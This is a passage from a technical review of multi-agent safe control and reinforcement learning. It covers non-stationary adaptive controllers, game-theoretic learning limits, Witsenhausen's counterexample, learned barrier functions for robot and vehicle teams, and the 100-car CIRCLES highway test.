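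Suppose both gains start at zero and the offset at 0.1 metres. The offset grows to 0.14, and each controller correctly infers an effective coefficient of 1.4. Both set their gains to 1.4, and the offset becomes −0.20. Each now infers a coefficient of 0, which is correct for the step just observed, and sets its gain back to zero. The gains keep alternating between 0 and 1.4, the offset grows in size by 40% at every step, and the vehicle passes the kerb on the seventh step, as it did with the two fixed controllers. Either controller alone would have brought the offset to zero on the second step.

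RL researchers call this non-stationarity, meaning that the dynamics one agent faces change because other agents change their policies. Every estimate in the example was accurate for the past but wrong for the next step, because the estimated quantity changed in response to the estimates. Proofs for adaptive control exclude this case. The Lyapunov function in the third section contains the distance to a constant ideal gain k*, but here the ideal gain for controller 1 is 1.4 − k₂, which changes whenever controller 2 learns. Stored experience causes the same problem for an RL agent, because old data describe the effects of actions against policies that the other agents no longer use.

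Smaller updates can prevent the oscillation. Suppose n controllers share the plant and each moves its gain only a fraction η of the way to its computed value. Each update then multiplies the error in the total gain by 1 − nη. The total settles only if η is below 2/n, which is 2 for a single controller and 0.2 for ten.

The right fraction thus depends on how many others are adapting, which a controller may have no way to find out. Choosing a small fraction as a precaution also lets the offset grow more on an unstable plant. If a controller chooses η = 0.1 in case there are ten, but is alone, the offset doubles before it begins to shrink. With η = 1, it would have grown by only 40%.

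### Coupling and the limit on uncertainty

Better coordination would solve the problem of the two steering controllers, but some limits remain even when all controllers cooperate. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, extend the limit of Xie and Guo from the previous section to a network of plants:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j(t)) + u_i(t) + d_i(t)

The weight a_ij describes how strongly plant j affects plant i, and d_i is a disturbance. The function f is unknown. Li and Shi prove that the limit on its long-distance steepness L, which was 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91) for a single plant, becomes

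(3/2 + √2) / C

where C is the largest total coupling weight on any one plant. The total includes the plant's effect on itself and ignores signs.

The division by C comes from adding up prediction errors. As with a single plant, the controller predicts f(x_j) from the closest earlier state, but here any plant in the network may have visited that state. Plant i receives all its neighbours' prediction errors, multiplied by the weights, so CL replaces L in the comparison between growth and learning.

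If a plant has a weight of 1 on itself and 0.4 from each of three neighbours, the total is 2.2. If all four weights are 1, the total is 4.

| Largest total coupling C | Limit on L with network-wide data | L below which local data provably suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

The middle column applies when every controller sees the measurements and actions of the whole network, whether a central controller decides for everyone or each controller decides for itself. The last column applies when controllers see only their own plant and its neighbours, and it follows from a weaker result. Li and Shi prove that some controller succeeds below a value that depends on the network and is at least 1/C, but they do not prove that local controllers fail above it. They recover the full limit if the controllers also pass the largest and smallest states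 through the network between steps.

The theorem assumes that all plants share the same f, that each has its own actuator, that each controller knows the weights of the links into its plant, and that the disturbances are bounded, though the bound may be unknown. At or above the limit, every control law fails for some network and some f. A particular network may have a higher limit, since each plant's measurements also provide information about the shared f that helps control the others.

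Li and Shi prove a second, looser limit for networks in which all weights have the same sign and every plant affects every other, directly or through other plants. No controller can stabilise such a network for every f if L is at least 4 divided by the smallest nonzero weight. If every plant in the network has four weights of 1, stabilisation is possible when L is below 0.73 and impossible when L is 4 or more. The theorems don't cover the values in between.

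### Other agents as players

Li and Shi's controllers share one objective, but drivers, companies and their software often have different ones. Game theory models each of them as a player that minimises its own cost function. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own. If learning led to such an equilibrium, every agent would eventually face opponents with fixed policies, and the non-stationarity would end.

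The simplest dynamic case is the linear-quadratic game. All players act on one linear plant,

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

and each pays a quadratic cost for the state and for its own action. If the other players keep their policies fixed, each player faces an ordinary linear-quadratic control problem. Policy gradient, a standard RL method that repeatedly moves a policy's parameters in the direction that improves its score, provably solves that problem for a single learner.

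Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) show in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that this success does not carry over to several learners. They prove that the only points at which all players stop learning are Nash equilibria. However, an equilibrium can be a saddle point of the joint learning process, which attracts the players from some directions and repels them in others. Players who start at random near such a saddle point, however close, will almost surely fail to converge to it.

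A toy game with two numbers shows how this can happen. Player 1 chooses x to minimise ½x² + 2xy, and player 2 chooses y to minimise ½y² + 2xy. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by changing only their own number, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both players update their numbers by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. If they start at (0.1, −0.1), player 1's gradient is x + 2y = −0.1, so x rises to 0.11, and y falls to −0.11 by the same calculation. Each update moves them 10% further from the equilibrium. They approach it only if x and y start exactly equal, which almost never happens with a random start.

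To see how common such games are, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with two state variables and a single action for each player. They varied the second player's costs and how its action affects the plant, and drew 1,000 random matrices A for each setting. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids. The share was at least 5% for all the costs they tried when the second player's action affected only one state variable. They also report a range of settings with no such games, but that range includes a case where the second player's action affects only one state variable, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% minimum. The percentages describe these random matrices and are not estimates for real machines.

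In two of the games, when learning started near the equilibrium, the policies moved away from it and settled into a cycle. Their average over time was not the equilibrium either. Such cycles can occur even with arbitrarily small learning steps.

This proof shows that the policies can fail to converge, but it doesn't show that the system becomes unsafe. A player's cost in these games is finite only if the shared plant is stable, so policies can cycle forever while the plant remains under control. But an engineer who wants to certify the outcome of training has no final set of policies to check. The certificate would have to cover every policy on the cycle and the changes from one to the next.

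Learning is more stable in zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Suppose player 2 in the toy game instead tries to maximise player 1's cost, which is now ½x² + 2xy − ½y². With the same step size, the players spiral towards the equilibrium, and their distance from it shrinks by about 8% per update. Mazumdar and colleagues note that zero-sum linear-quadratic games cannot have the kind of saddle point that repels the learners.

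*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) proves that policy gradient converges to the equilibrium from any suitable starting policy, even one far from it. One player is the leader and the other the follower, and the leader uses a refined form of the gradient. Both must keep to policies with which the plant can be stable, since learning could otherwise destabilise it, as in the examples of Zhang and colleagues. The cost can remain finite even when the plant is unstable, so a learner cannot rely on it to detect instability.

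Convergence proofs exist for the H-infinity game and the adversarial training in the fourth section because both are zero-sum. A designer could therefore make learning converge by treating every other agent as an opponent, but in traffic the resulting policy would be as cautious as the robot that freezes in a crowd. It would prepare for drivers who are trying to cause a crash, and other drivers are not.

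### A shared aim without shared information

Control can be harder with several agents even when their aims don't conflict. When a single controller runs a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the best controller is linear, as the second section described. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that with two controllers the best ones can be nonlinear, even if they share a goal, know the plant exactly and act only once each.

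In his problem, the initial state x₀ is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 measures it exactly and adds u₁. Controller 2 measures the result with noise n, whose standard deviation is 1, and subtracts u₂:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁,  y = x₁ + n,  x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The two controllers together minimise the average of k²u₁² + x₂². This objective penalises the action of controller 1, which has good information, but not the action of controller 2, which has poor information.

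The standard example has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2 has to estimate x₀ from a noisy measurement, and the average cost is about 0.96. If controller 1 drives the state to zero, its average control cost is 1. The best linear policies do hardly better than doing nothing. Witsenhausen's policy instead moves the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative, at an average control cost of 0.404. Controller 1 thereby uses the plant's state to signal to controller 2, which can almost always tell +5 from −5 despite the noise and cancels the state nearly perfectly.

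Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recomputed these costs and searched numerically for a better policy:

| Policies | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear policies | 0.96 |
| Two levels, +5 and −5 | 0.404 |
| Best found by numerical search | 0.174 |
| Any controllers that share all measurements | 0 |

The last row comes from *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026). If controller 2 also received the measurement of x₀, it could compute x₁ and cancel it exactly, and controller 1 would not need to act. The entire cost in the other rows is therefore due to missing information.

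Lu and Li also prove exactly when linear policies are optimal. If σ is at most ½, they always are. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k, which sets the penalty on controller 1's effort, is large enough. At σ = 5, k must be at least about 1.98, ten times the value in the standard example. For smaller k, the best policy for controller 1 is nonlinear and lies outside a very broad class of functions, called tame, which includes polynomials and exponentials. Neural networks of fixed size with the usual building blocks are also tame, so none can represent the best policy exactly. The theorem does not exclude networks that perform very close to the optimum.

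A learning algorithm also has to find a good policy, and it can get stuck in a local minimum even when it searches only linear policies. In the standard example, linear policies reach the cost of 0.96 at two separate minima, where controller 1 leaves either about 96% of the state in place or only about 4%. Zhu and Başar studied longer chains, in which each controller sees only a noisy version of the state left by the previous one. A controller in the middle must decode the message from the controller before it and send one to the next, using a single action that also affects the state. With three controllers and linear messages, they found a case with three local minima, and the best of the three switched abruptly at two points as the spread of the initial state changed. A gradient method that follows one minimum could therefore stay there long after another has become better.

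These results concern average cost and may not hold for a worst-case objective. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) cites the result that linear controllers outperform nonlinear ones when the objective is a worst-case induced norm, a ratio of output size to input size like the H-infinity norm. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) kept the quadratic cost but let an adversary choose disturbances within fixed bounds. In that version, policies that move the state to a set of discrete levels again beat linear ones, by a factor that can be arbitrarily large. Robust control uses both kinds of worst case, so whether linear controllers are good enough for a team depends on which one the designer chooses.

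## What has been proved and measured in multi-agent systems?

A safety proof for several agents depends on what it assumes about how the other agents behave. The most convenient assumption is that all agents run software from the same designer and follow the same rule. Pedestrians and human drivers do not, so a robot among them must bound or estimate their movements. Most of the evidence is mathematical or simulated. Researchers have tested a few methods on small drones, and one large road test used learned speed controllers in 100 cars, but it was designed to save fuel rather than to test a safety guarantee.

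### Sharing one barrier between two robots

A control barrier function limits how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe set. When two robots drive towards each other along a corridor at speeds v₁ and v₂, the gap between them depends on both actions. Let h be the gap minus the smallest gap allowed. With a rate of 1 per second, the barrier condition is

v₁ + v₂ ≤ h

Neither robot can check this without knowing the other's speed. A central computer could solve one quadratic program for the whole team, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 with three robots to 190 with twenty.

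The usual alternative is to split the condition between the robots. If each approaches the other at no more than h/2, the sum of their speeds cannot exceed h. At h = 2 m, each may drive at up to 1 m/s. This reduces performance somewhat, because a robot approaching a parked one must also slow to 1 m/s, although 2 m/s would be safe. The split also fails if one robot ignores its limit. If robot 2 approaches at 3 m/s, robot 1 would have to reverse at 1 m/s to satisfy the condition, but its own limit still allows it to drive forward.

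Logarithms make the division easy when there are many neighbours. *CaRT* (Tsukamoto, Rivière and colleagues, 2023) scales each distance so that it is 0 at the smallest safe separation and 1 at the edge of the robot's sensing range. It then multiplies these margins and takes the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term per neighbour. Margins of 0.5 and 0.1 contribute 0.69 and 2.30, so the nearer neighbour dominates. Each robot can compute its own terms from what it senses. A separate tracking controller keeps the real robot within a bounded distance of the resulting safe path, much like the tube controller in the second section. The proof covers nonlinear robots under bounded disturbances and random noise, but it requires a known model.

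### Barriers learned by graph networks

An engineer can write down a barrier function h for two robots in a corridor, but finding a valid one is much harder when many robots with limited actuation move among obstacles and their neighbours keep changing. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a graph neural network to learn one. Each agent and obstacle is a node, and an edge connects an agent to everything within its sensing radius. The same network computes a barrier value for every agent from that agent's edges, so the size of the network does not depend on the number of agents.

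The barrier value must not jump when a neighbour crosses the sensing radius, so a neighbour at that radius must have no influence on the value or its slope. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one function meets this requirement and the barrier condition, it keeps a team of any size safe. But the condition for one agent depends on its neighbours' actions. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, acknowledges that an agent therefore cannot solve the condition alone. Both versions train a policy network alongside the barrier to address this, and each agent runs the policy on local information.

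In hardware tests of GCBF+, a swarm of drones exchanged positions and docked on a moving target without collisions. The theorem assumes that the barrier condition holds at every relevant state, but training only reduces violations at sampled states. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) note in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that learned graph barriers scale to more than a thousand agents but remain unverified.

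GCBF+ also needs known dynamics and a controller that can already do the task. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements. Its method, DGPPO, starts from any fixed policy and records the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if all agents follow it. This value is a valid barrier function, because following the policy for another step cannot lower it. For example, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² from 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop. If an obstacle is 3 m ahead, the value is 1 m, and it stays at 1 m while the robot brakes. RL algorithms can estimate such values from simulated steps, without the equations of motion.

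DGPPO improves the policy and the barrier together. Each update lowers the task cost where the policy meets the barrier condition and reduces the violation where it does not. DGPPO averages only the violations, so safe states cannot offset unsafe ones. For example, a violation of 1 in one state and a surplus of 1 in another would ordinarily average to zero, but DGPPO counts the surplus as zero and gets 0.5.

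On tasks in three simulation engines, DGPPO had a safety rate near 100% and performed the tasks as well as methods that ignore safety. It used the same settings on every task, while earlier methods needed tuning for each one. The proof that the value function is a barrier applies to the exact function, which the networks only approximate. The policy also learns from its own violations, so it has to train in a simulator.

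Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, argue that GCBF+ looks only one step ahead, so in dense crowds its agents come too close to each other and then jam or collide. They also argue that DGPPO can be too cautious because it balances safety against progress with penalty weights set by hand. Their alternative combines a pull towards the goal with a push away from the boundary of the safe set. The weight on the push is zero if the goal-directed action already satisfies the barrier condition. Otherwise, it is the smallest weight that makes the combined action satisfy the condition.

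Networks trained with eight agents worked in simulations with hundreds or thousands, and were safer than GCBF+. In a hardware test, eight Crazyflie drones swapped places among static and moving obstacles that were not part of the training. However, the formula for the weight does not include actuator limits, so when agents have little room, the resulting control may exceed what the motors can deliver.

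### Vehicles that can always brake

In dense traffic, a barrier filter that looks one step ahead can reach a state where no available action is safe, like the robot near the wall whose brakes were too weak for its speed. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee's method from November 2026 prevents this with the same idea as DGPPO, but uses a backup policy that the designer fixes in advance, in which every vehicle brakes to a standstill along its route. The filter predicts this manoeuvre for all vehicles and records the smallest clearance during it.

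Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, 12 m behind a stationary one, and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 m to stop, so the recorded clearance is 2 m. The filter permits only actions that do not reduce this clearance too fast. Braking always meets this condition, so the filter has a solution at every step, even with limited brakes and steering. Xu and colleagues prove that their filter has this property, called recursive feasibility.

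The filter also uses the exact rectangular shape of each vehicle, whereas many earlier filters draw a circle around it. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, that circle is 4.8 m across, which is wider than a normal lane. Rectangles make it harder to divide the safety condition between vehicles. Over a finite time step, two turning vehicles affect their clearance jointly, so the usual two halves of the condition no longer add up to the whole. Xu and colleagues derive a split that remains valid. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step and then computes its own action.

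The proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate, that they move exactly as the model predicts, and that every message arrives without delay, so it doesn't cover icy roads or lost messages. In simulations on maps of a real roundabout and intersection, the filter prevented every collision that an unsafe learned policy would have caused. With competing filters, vehicles collided, lost their safety guarantee or braked fully far more often. The filter also prevented all collisions during training while the policy adapted to new maps.

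Xu and colleagues then used recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles covering 115 km. There were no collisions with the filtered policies, and the median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers', although the simulated vehicles had the advantage of knowing each other's routes. Human drivers normally cover far more than 115 km between collisions, so the absence of collisions here is weak evidence about rare failures. The proof is stronger evidence, as long as its assumptions hold.

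A barrier can also shape the reward instead of filtering actions. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, penalise each simulated vehicle in proportion to how far the joint actions violate the barrier condition. At a four-way intersection, their policy performed better than policies with penalties based on distance or time to collision, and it was less sensitive to the choice of settings. The penalty encourages safety but does not guarantee it. The reward averages the penalties over all other vehicles and gives that average a weight of one third. With five vehicles, the worst possible violation towards one neighbour reduces the reward by 1/12, or 0.083, while driving at full speed adds up to 0.1. A vehicle can therefore gain reward in a step that takes it towards a collision, although it would lose later progress if it collided.

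### Removing the filter after training

A safety filter for a whole team takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured 16.9 milliseconds per step for a central filter with 20 robots, a third of the time available. A learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The filter also requires every robot's state and intended action. They therefore use it only during training.

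Switching off the safety filter after training does not work, as Yun and colleagues found with a single quadrotor. Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams of robots using the SAC algorithm with a filter, and the teams collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. One reason is that the filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, but the algorithm attributes the good result to the unsafe action. Another is that the filter keeps the robots out of dangerous situations, so the training data contain no examples of how to escape from them.

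Gadipudi and colleagues address the first problem by learning only from the actions the robots executed. They address the second by generating artificial states in which robots are about to collide, computing the filter's correction for each, and training the policy to imitate these corrections. This method, called distillation, doesn't require any robot to enter a dangerous state.

To see what remains of the guarantee, let ν be the amount by which the unfiltered policy violates the barrier condition, in metres per second. If the robots choose their velocities directly, then after each time step Δt

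h(t+1) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(t) − Δt ν(t)

The factor 1 − αΔt shrinks the effect of old errors. If ν never exceeds a limit ν_max, the accumulated error is bounded by a geometric series, and h never falls below −ν_max/α. A margin around each robot can cover this shortfall. With α = 2 per second and a margin of 0.1 m, the policy may violate the condition by almost 0.2 m/s at every step without causing a collision.

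However, training makes ν small only on average over the sampled states. Gadipudi and colleagues must therefore also assume that the deployed robots visit no region more than C times as often as the training samples did. For each pair of robots and each step, the probability of a collision is then at most

C × (average of ν²) / (α × margin)²

With C = 10, a typical violation of 0.002 m/s, and the same margin and α as before, the bound is 0.1% per pair and step. Summed over 200 steps, it reaches 60% for a team of three, which has three pairs. For a team of twenty it exceeds 100% and gives no information. The filter's hard guarantee thus becomes a probabilistic one that weakens with time and team size. Gadipudi and colleagues checked 75 trained policies, and the bounds held for all of them.

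The simulated results were much better than such a calculation would suggest. The following table shows results for three robots that control their acceleration and run without a filter. The comparison method, CBF-RL, also uses a filter during training, but it teaches safety through the reward.

| Obstacles and sensing | Distilled policy: episodes with a collision | Distilled policy: goals reached | CBF-RL: episodes with a collision | CBF-RL: goals reached |
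|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, local | 0% | 100% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 4, local | 0% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| 2, whole scene | 0.3% | 100% | 23.7% | 100% |
| 4, whole scene | 8.3% | 98.9% | 67.3% | 12.4% |

With local sensing, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 1,200 with three robots and 600 with one. If the three-robot episodes were independent, the collision rate in those scenes would be below 0.25% with 95% confidence. Policies given the whole scene as input did collide, so the result depends on the network's design as well as on distillation. A policy trained with three robots also ran with twenty, but it avoided all collisions only with eight or fewer. In hardware tests, up to five Crazyflies flew together without a filter.

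Robots that choose their velocities provably avoid collisions even during training. For robots that control acceleration, the barrier condition may again have no solution. The filter then allows a violation but penalizes it, so there is no longer a hard guarantee.

### Agents outside the designer's control

All these methods assume that the other robots satisfy their share of the barrier condition. A pedestrian can't be relied on to satisfy any of it, so the robot has to satisfy the whole condition itself. Treating the pedestrian as a worst-case disturbance leads to the freezing robot problem described in the previous section.

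Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, replaced the worst case with a bound learned from observed movements. Their barrier limits how fast the robot and another agent may approach each other:

closing speed ≤ √( a × (distance − safety margin) )

Here a is the acceleration the robot can always achieve relative to the other agent. With a = 2 m/s² and 2 m to spare, the speed limit is 2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 1 m, so the rule leaves twice the braking distance.

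The robot predicts each agent's next movement with a Gaussian process. At a chosen confidence level, the estimated prediction error defines a set of possible movements, and the filter looks for an action that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them. More data makes the set smaller and the robot less cautious. In simulation, about half of the other agents headed straight for their goals, and the rest avoided collisions to varying degrees. A barrier filter without the learned error bound often failed in these simulations, while the filter with the bound kept the robot safe much more often.

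The guarantee holds only at the chosen confidence level, and only if the model describes the other agents well. If the other agents change their behaviour in response to the robot, old data may no longer apply. The proof also requires that the robot can accelerate in any direction relative to them. Cheng and colleagues point out that a car at rest cannot do this because it cannot move sideways.

A method from March 2026 takes the adaptive route. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, consider a team of robots in which perhaps only one can see a given pedestrian. Every robot keeps an estimate x̂ of the pedestrian's state. For a state with a single number, the update is

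dx̂/dt = f(x̂) − δξ  and  dδ/dt = 2pξ² − σδ

The function f describes how the pedestrian would move without any action of their own, and p and σ are positive constants that the designer chooses. The signal ξ is the sum of the differences between the robot's estimate and those of its neighbours. If the robot sees the pedestrian, ξ also includes the difference between the robot's estimate and the pedestrian's true state. The correction gain δ rises while the estimates differ, and the term −σδ is leakage, as in the third section.

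Peng and colleagues prove that the estimation errors stay bounded, but not that they vanish. For example, if a robot's model treats a pedestrian as standing still while the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, a gain of 10 per second leaves the estimate 0.15 m behind. The size of the error depends on how strongly the pedestrian can act, which the designer does not have to know in advance.

Each robot then evaluates the joint barrier with its estimates and subtracts a second adaptive correction, so that satisfying this local version also satisfies the true one. The proof gives a deterministic guarantee. It requires that the robots form a connected network, that each uncontrolled agent is visible to at least one robot, and that all the robots know the current value of the joint barrier. For collision avoidance, a measured distance can supply this value.

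The barrier's definition also allows the robots' actions to take any value. Real motors are limited, and a robot that moves at 1 m/s cannot keep away from a cyclist who rides straight at it at 5 m/s. The only evidence besides the proof is a simulation.

### Robust Markov games

Other agents may also have aims of their own and learn to pursue them. A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several players, each with its own reward. In a robust Markov game, each player also has an uncertainty set for the transition probabilities. For fixed policies, the value for player i satisfies

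v_i(s) = average over joint actions a of [ r_i(s, a) + β × min over p in P_i(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v_i(s′) ]

This is the robust equation from the fourth section, except that the action a now contains one choice from every player. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its own worst-case value by changing only its own policy. The players may guard against different dangers. For example, one driver may prepare for a slippery road while another on the same road prepares for weak brakes.

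Learning such an equilibrium can take a great deal of data, because the next state depends on the joint action. If each player has five actions, three players have 125 joint actions in every state, and ten players have almost 9.8 million. In 2024 Laixi Shi, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs a nearly optimal number of samples in terms of the number of states, the length of the game and the desired accuracy. But the number of samples still grows with the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of players.

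Later that year, Shi and colleagues avoided this growth by defining the uncertainty differently. Their imagined adversary disturbs the outcome a player can expect after averaging over the other players' behaviour. Each player then needs to distinguish only its own actions, for a total of 50 with ten players and five actions each. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of players.

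The algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal determines what each player does, and no player can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore it. Drivers who meet at a junction usually have no such signal. The proofs also assume finitely many states and a simulator that can start from any of them. As with a single agent, the guarantee covers expected return, not individual accidents.

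### One hundred cars on a highway

Physical tests with several learned controllers began on a small scale. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes experiments in which model cars ran policies trained entirely in simulation. Adding noise to the states and actions during training reduced travel time at a roundabout by 5%, and training against an adversary worked better.

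Like the cruise control systems in the previous section, human drivers tend to amplify speed changes, which produces stop-and-go waves. In an earlier test on a circular track with more than 20 cars, a single car with a hand-designed controller reduced the variance of speed by 50–80% and fuel consumption by 20–40%. In the largest test, CIRCLES, a consortium of universities working with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, examined whether a small share of automated cars could also smooth real highway traffic.

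The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where sensors along a four-mile stretch record every vehicle's path. Brook-Jones (2022) reported in the trade press that all 100 cars were Nissan Rogues, but Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), who ran the test, describe a mixed fleet of Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*.

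Their design has two layers. A central server collects traffic data and sends target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car combines the target with data from the car's own sensors. The commercial traffic data arrive about three minutes late and cover segments of roughly half a mile, so the server also uses the speed each test car reports every second.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, trained the learned controllers with PPO in a single-lane simulator. The first car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24, the automated car followed it, and simulated human drivers came behind. The reward penalised the fuel consumption of the automated car and its followers, hard acceleration, and large gaps, since without the gap penalty the best way to save fuel would have been to stop. Only one car learned at a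 time, and the team then copied the finished policy to the fleet. This avoids the non-stationarity of joint learning, but the recorded car cannot react to the learner.

The deployed policy chose only the speed and gap settings of the car's factory cruise control, which still controlled the following distance. Another version controlled acceleration directly, with a failsafe that braked at 3 m/s² whenever a cautious estimate of the time to collision fell below six seconds. With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the failsafe would brake at any gap below 30 m.

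This failsafe is sensible but doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 150 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 m, so a follower 30 m behind has only 86 m to stop. Jang and colleagues used the rule in simulation to improve training and note that the real cars had many other failsafes.

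They also simulated the deployed controller in three kinds of traffic, with 4% of the cars automated. The ranges come from two versions of the central planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel saved | Change in traffic flow | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | 17–23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | 3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free flow | 0% | +2% | 0% |

BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of the team's account, gives energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars in the road test. This figure is close to the simulated result for a stop-and-go wave, but it does not cover the whole highway.

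An effect on the whole highway is hard to detect because traffic changes from day to day with demand, weather and accidents. If fuel consumption per mile typically varies by 10% between days, a comparison of five test days with five ordinary days would have a standard error of about 6%. A saving of 3%, as in the simulated bottleneck, would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Comparing cars near the automated ones with cars farther away on the same day avoids this problem, but the two groups of drivers may differ. Drivers who dislike a large gap in front of them may change lanes, so those who stay behind an automated car may be calmer than average to begin with. A test could separate this effect from that of the controllers by switching the controllers on and off at random times while the same cars keep driving.

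## Do combined methods or learned models remove the limits?

A robust controller remains conservative even after measurements have ruled out most of the cases it was designed to handle. An adaptive controller uses those measurements to adjust, but its early errors can be large. Several designs combine the two by accounting for every parameter value that still fits the data and narrowing that set as new measurements arrive. Another approach replaces the engineer's equations with a neural network that learns the dynamics.

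### Ruling out parameter values

Set-membership estimation keeps track of all the parameter values that could explain the measurements so far. The designer supplies a starting set and a bound on the disturbance, and each measurement then eliminates the values that would require a larger disturbance. For the one-step plant of the first section, with |w| ≤ 0.1, a value of a survives a step if

|x(t+1) − u(t) − a x(t)| ≤ 0.1

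Suppose a is really 1.8, but the designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 2.4. The vehicle starts at 0.9, and at each step the controller cancels the midpoint of the surviving interval. With disturbances of 0.05, −0.08 and 0, the interval develops like this:

| Offset before the step | Values of a that fit this step | Values that fit all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.74 to 1.97 | 1.74 to 1.97 |
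| 0.59 | 1.49 to 1.83 | 1.74 to 1.83 |
| −0.11 | 0.91 to 2.69 | 1.74 to 1.83 |

The midpoint is off by at most 0.11 after one step and at most 0.045 after two. The third step doesn't improve the estimate, because *a* has little effect when the vehicle is close to the middle of its lane.

With several unknown constants, the remaining values form a region instead of an interval. A common estimate is the region's Chebyshev centre, the centre of the smallest ball that contains it. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) shows that the ball's radius bounds the estimate's error with certainty, unlike the two-standard-deviation bound of a Gaussian process.

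The set does not always shrink to a single point. According to *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019), earlier work proved that it does with probability 1 if the motion is persistently exciting, the bound on the disturbance is tight, and the computer stores the exact set. A bound is tight if real disturbances come arbitrarily close to it. If the designer assumes gusts of up to 0.1 but they never exceed 0.05, the interval for a cannot become narrower than 0.1 while the vehicle stays in its lane. The exact set can also become arbitrarily complicated, so practical controllers enclose it in a simpler shape. The paper proves that convergence is still possible with shapes of fixed complexity.

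### Robust adaptive model predictive control

A tube planner can use the surviving set directly. In the second section, the tube had a half-width of *h* + 0.1 when the uncertainty in *a* was *h*. If *h* falls from 0.4 to 0.11, the vehicle can plan offsets of up to 0.79 metres instead of 0.5.

The planner must still have a valid plan after the model changes during operation, and *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (Köhler, Kötting and colleagues, 2019) proves that it does under certain conditions. The new parameter set always lies inside the old one, so the old tube already contains everything the plant can still do. The planner's central prediction follows the midpoint of the set, so it may move, but never by more than the uncertainty shrinks. In the example, the midpoint moves by 0.66 on the first step, from 1.2 to 1.86, and the half-width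 of the interval falls by 1.09.

Their method covers nonlinear plants and describes the size of the tube at each future step by a single number, so it needs only moderately more computation than ordinary model predictive control. The constraints must hold for the whole parameter set, but the planner optimises performance for a separate best estimate. The proof has four main conditions:

- The unknown parameters are constant and enter the equations linearly.
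- Disturbances add to the next state and stay within a known bound.
- The engineer knows a feedback rule that keeps neighbouring trajectories close together.
- A valid plan exists at the start.

The last condition is why the first step remains unprotected. In the lane example, no valid plan exists from an offset of 0.9, and the first measurement arrives too late to help.

The limits for fast-growing nonlinear plants also remain, because Li and Xie's proof holds even for a controller that keeps the exact interval of values that fit the data.

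### Barrier functions that adapt

Safety filters can also use adaptation. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) introduced adaptive barrier functions, but their condition does not allow the safety margin h to fall at all, so a robot two metres from a wall could never move closer. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) relaxed this condition.

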